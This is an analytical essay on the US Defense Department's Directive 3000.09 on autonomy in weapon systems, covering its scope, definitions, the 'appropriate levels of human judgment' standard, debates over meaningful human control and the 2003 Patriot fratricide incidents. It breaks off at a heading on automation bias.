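# Military directives on human judgment: what they require of autonomous systems, and whether they reach beyond weapons

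## Why armed forces write their own rules on autonomy

Armed forces govern their use of autonomous machines mostly through internal rules, which a defence ministry can write and change without a vote in any legislature. The best known is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the version that took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive sets the conditions under which the US military may develop and use weapons that pick out and attack targets by themselves. Above all, it requires designers to leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

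The directive also bears on whether the law should keep people in charge of important civilian activities, as some writers on AI risk want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a paper on how people might gradually lose influence to AI, lists rules that would mandate human oversight of critical decisions and limit AI autonomy in particular domains. For critical infrastructure, *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) would accept more autonomy only where operators can monitor a system, interrupt it and take back control in time, and where people keep the high-consequence decisions. American legislators have begun to propose similar rules. Khan, who tracks US bills on technology and work, reports a sharp increase in them since 2025 and finds a wide range of "human-in-the-loop" provisions.

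If a legislature went further and required people to operate or approve certain physical activities, such as moving freight, running a production line or managing a power supply, the armed forces would probably be exempt, judging by existing AI law. What would their own rules require instead?

The gap would matter to the people who propose such laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, and to work much less well if some countries decline to adopt them. Exempting the military would leave a similar gap within a country that has adopted them. That gap could also be hard to see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could shrink in steps too subtle to detect until humans have already lost authority, and argues that human control still needs a formal definition.

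### What civilian AI law leaves out

The European Union's AI Act contains the plainest exemption. Article 2(3), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. Recital 24 bases the military exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states, and on the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law.

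The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. If a manufacturer sells the same warehouse robot to an army and a supermarket chain, then on a plain reading the Act covers the supermarket's robots but not the army's. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, argues that other applicable laws may limit the exception further, and that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice. That is presumably a bigger problem for police forces than for army depots, whose purposes are clearly military.

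The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law has different exemptions for national security and national defence. The European Commission (2025), in its proposal for a Council decision on the treaty, explains that states may exclude national-security activities on the understanding that those activities still respect international human rights law. The convention excludes national defence entirely, in line with the Council of Europe's Statute, and without that understanding. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by SecurityWeek, called the wording of the treaty's principles "overbroad and fraught with caveats". SecurityWeek itself remarked that in tense times a state can call almost anything national security, but a defence ministry would not need to do so because defence is already excluded.

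In the United States, the nearest equivalent for federal agencies is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office numbered M-25-21. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its effects, train its operators and ensure human oversight suited to the use. Where practicable, agencies must also build in a fail-safe. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it controls the safety-critical functions of government facilities, or moves robots, vehicles or industrial equipment able to cause significant injury. These uses are close to the physical activities a civilian mandate would cover, although "suitable" oversight does not necessarily require a person to approve each action.

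M-25-21 does not apply to AI that forms a component of a "national security system". The exemption depends on the type of computer system and does not cover the Pentagon as a whole. NIST's *national security system* entry, which repeats the statutory definition, includes systems that form part of a weapon or are critical to the direct fulfilment of military missions. It excludes "routine administrative and business applications", such as logistics and payroll, from the military-missions category. However, a system that handles classified information under permanent protection counts as a national security system even if its use is routine. An unclassified AI program that schedules deliveries to a base would therefore seem to stay under M-25-21, but not if it ran on a classified network.

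It is unclear how much protection that gives. After a written risk assessment, an agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards for a particular application if following them would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days. M-25-21 is also an executive memorandum that rescinded and replaced an earlier one, M-24-10, and a later memorandum could replace it.

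### The ladder of US rules

American military rules have several ranks, and a rule's rank determines who can undo it. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets out the ranks inside the department, which has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025. The President and Congress have authority over the department's rules.

| Kind of rule | Who issues it | Who can change it | Example |
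|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Congress, by the same route | The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law |
| Presidential memorandum | The President | The President or a successor | NSPM-11 of June 2026, which ordered a replacement for the 2023 text |
| Directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Directive 3000.09 |
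| Instruction | The senior official in charge of the field, such as an under secretary | That official, or a superior | Instruction 8500.01, on cybersecurity |
| Military standard | The department's technical offices | The office responsible for the standard | Military Standard 882E, on system safety |
| Secretarial memorandum | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The memorandum of February 2020 that adopted the department's AI ethical principles |

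Directives state policy and assign responsibilities. Instructions may add general procedures, and the manuals below them give detailed ones. A military standard is a technical document that gains force when a higher rule or a contract cites it, as Directive 3000.09 cites Standard 882E for system safety. Memorandums do not fit neatly into this hierarchy, because a secretarial policy memorandum can set policy outside the normal drafting process with the full authority of the Secretary. The department also has "directive-type" memorandums for urgent matters. It must incorporate these into a permanent rule, reissue them or cancel them within two years unless it grants an extension.

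Normally, the responsible office within the department drafts a text, other parts of the department comment, lawyers review it, and an official at the right level signs it. Once drafting is over, the standard timetable allows 160 working days for a new or reissued rule, 98 for a substantive change and 51 for a cancellation, though the President or the Secretary can ask for a faster timetable. Congress can intervene by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) records that Congress has so far mainly demanded notice and reports concerning Directive 3000.09, including notice within 30 days of any change to the text.

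The department's current drafting rules cap an ordinary directive at 12 pages and keep procedures out of it. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 runs to 24 pages and lays out a review procedure at length. Unless the department waives these rules, a successor directive would have to drop that procedure or move it into an instruction or manual, which officials below the Deputy Secretary can sign and later amend.

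### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Engineers usually call a machine automated when it carries out fixed steps under conditions its designers foresaw, and autonomous when it chooses among possible actions to pursue a goal. A conveyor belt that stops when a sensor trips is automated, while a vehicle that finds its own way across a depot is autonomous, at least in its steering. The boundary is blurry, and the people who write rules draw it in different places.

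Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. The Congressional Research Service points out that this definition depends on the operator's role and not on how sophisticated the technology is. The White House's definition of AI, in M-25-21, depends on the software instead. It counts no system as too simple to be AI, but it excludes any system whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote. A missile-defence battery that ran entirely on hand-written rules could therefore be an autonomous weapon under the directive and fall outside the White House's definition of AI. Similarly, a civilian law that covered "AI" in the White House's sense would miss a warehouse that ran without staff on conventional programming.

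A second vocabulary describes where the person stands. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without either. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the directive's own categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, because it engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
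- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon has a human on the loop, since the operator can halt an engagement.
- An autonomous weapon without such supervision has its human out of the loop.

The terms "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe human control only loosely. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target, though nobody has to approve the final moment of attack. "In the loop" can therefore mean that someone made a decision some time before the machine acted, which is less control than most readers would assume. "Out of the loop" can also mislead, by suggesting more independence than a system has. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* uses it for infrastructure that runs without routine human intervention but within safety constraints and fallback mechanisms that people set in advance.

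Approval of every action is also losing favour in civilian work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each step once AI agents carry out long chains of actions. It proposes human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk and reversibility of the action, along with monitoring, batch review and oversight assisted by other AI systems. Developers could relax the approval requirements as agents prove reliable. Under such a mandate, people would move over time from approving actions ("in the loop") to supervising them ("on the loop"), so civilian and military practice may differ less than a demand for "human approval" implies.

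### The directive from 2012 to 2023

Carter signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. Its stated aim was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. A week later, the Federation of American Scientists published the directive's list of possible causes of such failures, which included human error, faulty code, lost communications, and enemy hacking, jamming and decoys. It also noted that the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had urged the department that summer to use autonomy "more aggressively" in military missions. The directive addressed the danger that weapons would malfunction or hit the wrong thing as the military used more autonomy, but it set no limit on how much autonomy there should be.

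The catalogue publisher GlobalSpec lists an intermediate version from May 2017, but the first major update came in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gave fairly routine reasons for it: the department and the world had changed over ten years, and directives must be renewed within set periods. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, called it "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* and added that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

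Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, went through the new text passage by passage. He had led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, and he found that the new one kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the core definition of an autonomous weapon. Senior officials still had to approve certain weapons twice, and the Deputy Secretary could still waive that review in an emergency.

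Scharre noted several changes that tightened the policy. Weapons must now complete their engagements within a geographic area, as well as a period of time, that fits the commander's intentions. Substantial changes to an approved weapon require a new review. The revision also tied the directive to the department's AI ethical principles and created a working group to support the reviewing officials. Scharre thought the most significant clarification was the definition of "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Under this definition, a developer cannot call a weapon semi-autonomous merely because an operator told it which kind of vehicle to look for.

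Other changes loosened the directive. The 2012 text required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence". The 2012 version also exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if people were stationed alongside them and could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version drops that condition for networked defence, and it lets the military put a supervised weapon on an uncrewed vessel, to defend the vessel, without special approval. The requirement for physical presence was about as close as the directive came to the kind of duty a civilian mandate would impose, and the department dropped it in a revision that its own officials described as minor.

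Critics agreed that little had changed and objected to this. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the Pentagon with taking its procedures seriously but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal dangers of autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24 but still forbade nothing.

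The 2023 directive also kept the list of exclusions, and may have lengthened it. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that he believed the 2012 directive had excluded cyber systems, and that the department saw no need to add them because other policies covered them. The earlier list, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, names cyberspace systems, unarmed unmanned platforms, mines and some munitions. The 2023 text adds autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems", a description that fits a depot's forklifts or a base's power plant.

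## Which systems Directive 3000.09 covers and which it leaves out

Under paragraph 1.1 of its 2023 text, the directive binds every organisation in the Department of Defense, from the military services to the defence agencies, but nobody outside the department. Human Rights Watch points out that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones, and that no government-wide policy governs autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

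Within the department, the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design to use in the field, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The force they apply need not be lethal or even physical, so a transmitter that jams enemy radar may qualify as a weapon system. The directive's term, "autonomous weapon system", is therefore broader than "lethal autonomous weapon system", the term used by the Congressional Research Service and many news reports.

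The paragraph then lists seven exclusions:

1. autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
2. unarmed platforms (vehicles, aircraft and vessels without weapons), whether or not they have a crew and however autonomous they are
3. unguided munitions, such as ordinary artillery shells
4. munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by laser or wire
5. mines
6. unexploded ordnance
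7. autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The directive excludes unguided and manually guided munitions, which have little or no autonomy to regulate. That reason does not explain why it excludes mines, since a mine strikes whatever sets it off without anyone deciding at the time. The cyberspace exclusion is broad. Software that broke into an enemy network and shut down a power station by itself would apparently fall outside the directive, however little people were involved in the attack.

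The last exclusion was new in 2023, and the one for unarmed platforms became wider. The Department of Defense's 2012 text exempted unarmed platforms only if they were "unmanned". The 2023 text omits that word, so an unarmed ship that steers itself is now excluded even if it carries a crew. These changes probably made little practical difference, because a directive on weapon systems never governed equipment such as forklifts. But they make it harder to argue that the directive covers supply or base equipment by implication.

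### Who selects the target

The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if it selects its own targets and semi-autonomous if an operator selects them. An operator-supervised weapon counts as autonomous, but its controls must let the operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon may still automatically search for, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, determine when to fire and home in on the target, as long as the operator controls which targets it attacks.

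The operator must be a person, so a program that commands a drone cannot count as the drone's operator. The 2012 text used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch notes that the 2023 text drops "human" but defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

The meaning of "select" is less clear. In 2012 the Department of Defense defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which is a decision. The 2023 text defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which could mean something less than a decision, such as an image-recognition program labelling a shape as a tank. But the 2023 text also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify "potential targets", so the two passages are consistent only if identifying a target "for engagement" means choosing to attack it.

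A "specific target group" means a particular formation, not a type of target, but this definition also leaves room for doubt. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to the article, it is doubtful that the original human judgment still covers attacks on individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful attack.

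The directive's wording supports that doubt. The operator chose a particular set of tanks, so the swarm remains semi-autonomous only if it can tell those tanks from others nearby. If it attacks any tank in the area, it is selecting targets by type and would be autonomous under the directive.

The two main definitions also overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets without an operator, but semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of the defence company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each attack. The article concludes that a weapon's category depends partly on whether its users choose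 to let it act alone.

The directive's approval rules mostly agree with that reading. They treat a weapon as semi-autonomous if it has no mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously. A change of settings or orders could therefore move a drone from one category to the other with no change to its hardware. The 2012 text guarded against one version of this problem by requiring semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they could not select new targets by themselves if they lost their communications link. The 2023 text has no such sentence, but it still requires any weapon to stop or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended.

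### What counts as a weapon system

Each of these definitions begins with "a weapon system", a term the directive leaves to the Pentagon's general dictionary. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, materials, services, people and any means of delivery they need for "self-sufficiency". NIST's glossary entry *Weapons System* repeats this definition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* lists a newer edition of the dictionary, dated December 2025, which may word the definition differently.

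Under this definition, a weapon system must include at least one weapon, but it can also include much else, such as radars, computers, trucks and crew. The 2021 edition of the dictionary has no entry for "weapon" by itself. Readers have to use the word's ordinary meaning, since the dictionary only supplements standard English ones.

### Six systems

To classify a system, one can first check whether the directive excludes it, then whether it is or belongs to a weapon system, and finally who selects its targets. The first step is enough to classify some systems.

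**A missile fired at a ship that the operator chose** is semi-autonomous because the operator selected the individual target. The exclusion for unguided munitions does not apply, since the missile is guided. If the missile finds the ship with its own seeker after launch, the directive relies on the crew's tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that the seeker detects only the chosen ship when it switches on. The category therefore depends partly on how the crew fires the missile. If the crew sent the same missile towards a crowded strait to hit whichever warship it found first, the missile would be acting as an autonomous weapon. If an operator steered it by wire all the way to the ship, the directive would not apply.

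**A munition that searches an area and picks its own target** is autonomous, because an operator who chooses a place and perhaps a type of target has not selected a specific target group. Just Security says the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably fits the definition. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025, can reportedly select and attack targets without any operator control. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous because the operator selected the target, although the munition could keep pursuing it after losing its link to the operator.

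Outside observers can find it hard to tell which kind of weapon an army has used. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, and some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Settling the question would require knowing what the operators did before each strike, which examining the drone might not reveal.

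An automatic gun defending a base against rockets is autonomous if, once switched on, it fires at them by itself. Rockets count as targets because the Department of Defense's dictionary defines a target as an "entity or object" that performs a function for the threat. If an operator can halt the gun in time, it is also operator-supervised. That label depends on the gun's design, so it applies even if the operator is not paying attention. To count as semi-autonomous, the gun would have to wait for the operator to choose each rocket or a specific group of them. A supervised gun that intercepts only objects in a fast or massed attack is exempt from senior review.

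**Software that ranks targets for a commander** is much harder to classify. It is neither a platform nor a munition, so unless it is a cyberspace capability, the only exclusion that could apply is the one for systems that are not weapon systems. A program built into a missile launcher is part of the launcher's equipment, and the directive explicitly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to point out potential targets and prioritise selected ones. But the program might instead run on a computer at headquarters and control no weapon, with the commander reading the list, picking a target and ordering a separate unit to fire. It would then seem to lack the weapon that the dictionary definition requires, so the directive would not apply to it.

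This result is odd because the Department of Defense's dictionary defines "targeting" as "selecting and prioritizing targets" and matching a response to them, which is largely what the software helps to do. The directive would cover the missile the unit fires, but not the ranking that led the commander to choose its target. The White House's civilian safeguards probably would not apply to the software either, since they exclude computer systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military missions. In that case, only the department's general rules on AI would apply to it.

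The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover an unarmed resupply truck, even one that drives itself. Carrying ammunition as cargo presumably does not make the truck armed, though the directive does not define "armed". Without the exclusion, one could argue that an ammunition truck is part of the weapon system it supplies.

If a workshop bolts a gun onto the truck, that exclusion no longer applies, and the truck and gun together form a weapon system. Its category then depends on how targets are selected, not on how the truck is driven. The armed truck is semi-autonomous if a soldier picks each target over a video link, even if it drove itself into position, and autonomous if the gun selects its own targets.

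American drones developed in a similar way. Human Rights Watch recalls the criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military had first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The 2023 text may partly address this criticism, since it explicitly requires senior approval for most autonomous weapons made by modifying an existing weapon. Even so, a truck's driving software could be years old before the truck carried a gun, and the directive's testing requirements would not have applied to it during those years.

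**A robot line that fills shells** is not a weapon system. It doesn't count as equipment related to the guns that fire the shells, because a gun can be self-sufficient in the field without a factory. The directive does cover the "acquisition" of weapons, which might include their production, but its central standard concerns human judgment over the use of force, and filling a shell is not a use of force. If the line makes ordinary unguided shells, the directive does not cover the shells either.

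Directive 3000.09 would therefore not apply even if a factory removed every worker from the line. Other rules on safety, explosives and procurement apply to the line and the unarmed truck, but any duty to keep people in charge of either would have to come from outside the directive.

### The dispute over targeting software

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that ordered a replacement for the 2023 directive, also prompted proposals to change the definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the directive's test already depends on what a system does, but that people still apply it to the drone or missile that delivers the force. Software can now combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike. The paper therefore proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is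 in a munition or in the software that commands one.

This already matters in practice. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting, a formal Pentagon programme. CSIS describes it as effectively the backbone of the department's plan to connect its forces. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets".

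Under the proposed definition, ranking software that only gives a commander a list still would not be an autonomous weapon, because it cannot engage anything. Software that sends attack orders straight to a drone without waiting for approval would be one. The 2023 text arguably gives the same answer in the second case, because the program and the drone together contain a weapon and no person has selected the target. The new definition would mainly help when one program directs many kinds of drone and the military buys and updates that program separately. Officials would then have to review the program as well as each drone.

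CSIS also describes its proposal much more broadly, saying the directive would then cover any agent inside the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That description would include the ranking software, because a commander may attack what it puts at the top of the list. It might also include a program that sends ammunition to an artillery battery, which would bring some supply work under a weapons rule. The proposed definition does not go that far, and CSIS does not discuss such supply software in its argument about scope. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and wants the United States to start experimenting with autonomous systems now, so slowing autonomy down is not its main aim.

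The Just Security article favours keeping the existing categories and explaining them better. It recommends that the Pentagon say how tightly bounded a specific target group must be and show how the definitions apply to current weapons. That would help with the scattered tanks, but it would not settle whether a program without a weapon is a weapon system. The article raises this problem in discussing "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. It says it is unclear where such agents would fall under the directive and calls on the Pentagon to clarify this, but does not propose an answer.

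Neither proposal addresses the changed definition of "target selection", which matters a great deal for software that ranks targets for a connected weapon. Suppose the program puts a vehicle at the top of its list, the commander approves it and a drone attacks. Under the 2012 wording, the commander selected the target, because the approval was the determination to attack it. Under the 2023 wording, one could argue that the program selected it by identifying it for engagement. The program and drone would then fit neither main category. They would not be autonomous, because a person had to approve the attack, and they would not be semi-autonomous, because no operator had selected the target. The drafters presumably did not intend this. Restoring the word "determination" would fix it, because the commander's approval would count as the selection, even if the commander gave it little thought.

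## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

A commander's approval may settle who selected a target, but it does not show that the commander exercised judgment. The central requirement of the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

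This duty applies to the weapon's design, which only has to make judgment possible, so a weapon can satisfy it even if its operator is distracted. The directive separately requires the people who authorise, direct or operate weapons to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. It comes closest to requiring anyone to exercise judgment when it quotes the department's AI ethical principles, which require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing, deploying and using AI.

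According to the Congressional Research Service, the phrase requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander could make all of those decisions before launch. The requirement cannot mean that a person must approve each shot, because the directive applies to autonomous weapons, which by definition select and engage targets without further intervention. Requiring approval for each shot would forbid the weapons the directive is meant to regulate.

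A civilian law that borrowed this wording would therefore do less than its supporters might expect. A freight law, for example, would require trucks to let a dispatcher exercise judgment, but would not require a dispatcher to be on duty.

### The provisions that give the phrase content

The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate" or "human judgment", and "appropriate levels of human judgment" gets most of its meaning from more specific provisions elsewhere in the text. Suppose an army sends a munition to search a valley for enemy radar vehicles and attack any it finds.

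First, the munition must keep to the period and area its commander intended, or else break off or get more input from an operator. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US government paper for United Nations talks, explains the time limit by noting that even an attack on an authorised target can be "unintended" if the facts change after the authorisation, for instance because the two sides agree a ceasefire. The directive sets no maximum period or area, so if the commander intends the munition to search the whole province for a day, those become the limits.

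The munition's controls must also be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The AI principles also require the department to be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. These rules do not clearly require the operator to keep a radio link to the munition throughout its flight. Only an operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, let a person stop an attack in time.

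Finally, the military services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment, and periodically review whether operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. These requirements are partly circular because they rely on the same undefined phrase, but they at least require operators to know the weapon's limits.

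These provisions are easier to test than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." An engineer can check whether a munition stops at the edge of its area, and senior officials must verify that several of the provisions are met before they approve certain weapons. But the provisions mostly govern how reliably the machine carries out a person's intentions and how well that person understands the machine, and they don't specify how much the person has to decide.

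### The argument over a flexible standard

The United States deliberately left the meaning of "appropriate" open. Its 2018 paper calls the word a "flexible term" and says that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. According to the paper, less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate, as with the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defensive systems, which can hit incoming missiles or other projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner. The United States expects such cases to multiply as the technology improves, and argues that rapid change could soon make any fixed international standard obsolete.

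The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon yet exercise "little, if any, judgment" when "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes. Automation can improve judgment by relieving people of basic tasks, and it can serve people's intentions even when it takes control from them. The paper's example is an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

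This is a good argument against treating a button as proof of judgment. But the paper does not say that reflexive approval would violate the directive, or how much judgment a given weapon needs. It says the directive reflects a "deliberate decision" to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". A later US submission, *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), lists uses of autonomy that include engaging specific targets the operator did not know about when activating the weapon.

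Campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2018) called for a legally binding instrument requiring such control over a weapon's critical functions, including selecting and engaging targets. According to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross similarly holds that decisions to kill and destroy are a human responsibility.

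Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control, argue that the term must help to establish accountability and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They say this requires good training and design, along with "exclusive control privileges" for human operators, meaning decisions that the machine may not take. They consider these privileges more important than training and design, especially at a person's last interaction with a weapon before it delivers force.

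The directive has many provisions on training and design, but it does not reserve any decision in this way for every weapon. According to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch has argued that "control", "judgment" and "intervention" are different terms for the same need. She is partly right, since all sides want people involved. But the dispute is about more than vocabulary, because the US position allows a weapon to find and attack targets its operator did not know about, while the campaigners want a person to control that choice.

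Meaningful human control is also hard to define. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite several attempts by scholars, states and campaigners to say which decisions people should keep. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) proposed levels of control based on research into how people supervise machines. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), the campaign group Article 36 considered whether states could assess control in their national weapon reviews.

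The United States has used this uncertainty in its own argument. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 10*, a bulletin from a disarmament group that follows the UN talks, reports that the United States called meaningful human control "divisive". The bulletin replied that most states had come to support the term, and that the US delegation "would prefer to talk about human judgment rather than control". The disagreement continued in 2025 over a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the United States called this a new term that the law of war does not require, and argued that treating the combined terms as one standard would leave more room for different interpretations.

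That objection applies to "appropriate levels" too. The critics' main complaint is that the phrase sets no minimum. According to NDTV's Bloomberg report, the directive "stops far short" of what campaigners for meaningful human control want. If less involvement can be more appropriate and there is no lower limit, almost any arrangement could qualify once the responsible officials consider it appropriate. The limits on time and area would still rule out some weapons, but they depend on the commander's own intentions. I think the critics are right about the text on this point, whatever the department's practice has been.

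### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A person in the loop may exercise little judgment, as the record of the Patriot air defence system shows. During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the system had mistaken both aircraft for enemy missiles and that three airmen died.

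*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account by an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to defend against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked in lower and more crowded airspace, where it was easier to misidentify an aircraft.

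The Army at first told crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles that flew too fast for a person to manage each step of the engagement. According to Hawley, the Army congratulated itself, became complacent and began to trust the automatic mode too much. He warned colleagues in 1992 but "got nowhere". In 2003, two of Patriot's 11 ballistic-missile engagements were attacks on friendly aircraft.

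The second shootdown is especially relevant to the directive because commanders had tried to add a human check. After the loss of the Tornado, they had crews keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Then electromagnetic interference created a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F/A-18. Hawley says the officer either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot it under pressure.

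A person therefore gave the order that released the missile but had not decided to attack anything. The 2023 text addresses this kind of mistake by saying that controls should be understandable, "such as by clearly indicating" which actions operators need to perform and which the system will perform. The 2012 version, as the United States quotes it, required understandable controls but did not give that example.

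The accounts differ on the main lesson. The US paper says studies of such accidents show that failures often come from operator error, and that better training and adherence to procedure could prevent them. Hawley agrees that the Army had prepared its crews badly, but he also blames the design. The automatic mode was "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points where an operator could influence the engagement. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Patriot's manufacturer described it as having a human override. An override is of limited use if the operator has only seconds to decide and no good reason to doubt the machine.

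Hawley adds that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, but Hawley considered it unjustified. The general who commissioned the Army's later study was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation" among the crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. He described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

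People also make fatal mistakes by ignoring machines. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake that involved no autonomous weapon. As a platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and machine gunners all seemed to confirm an enemy position. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two American soldiers. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, where soldiers have to infer intent from context. He is more open to autonomous weapons in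 structured airspace. The Patriot cases are a reason for caution even there, since ambiguity in the airspace over Iraq led to two fatal errors.

### Experiments on automation bias

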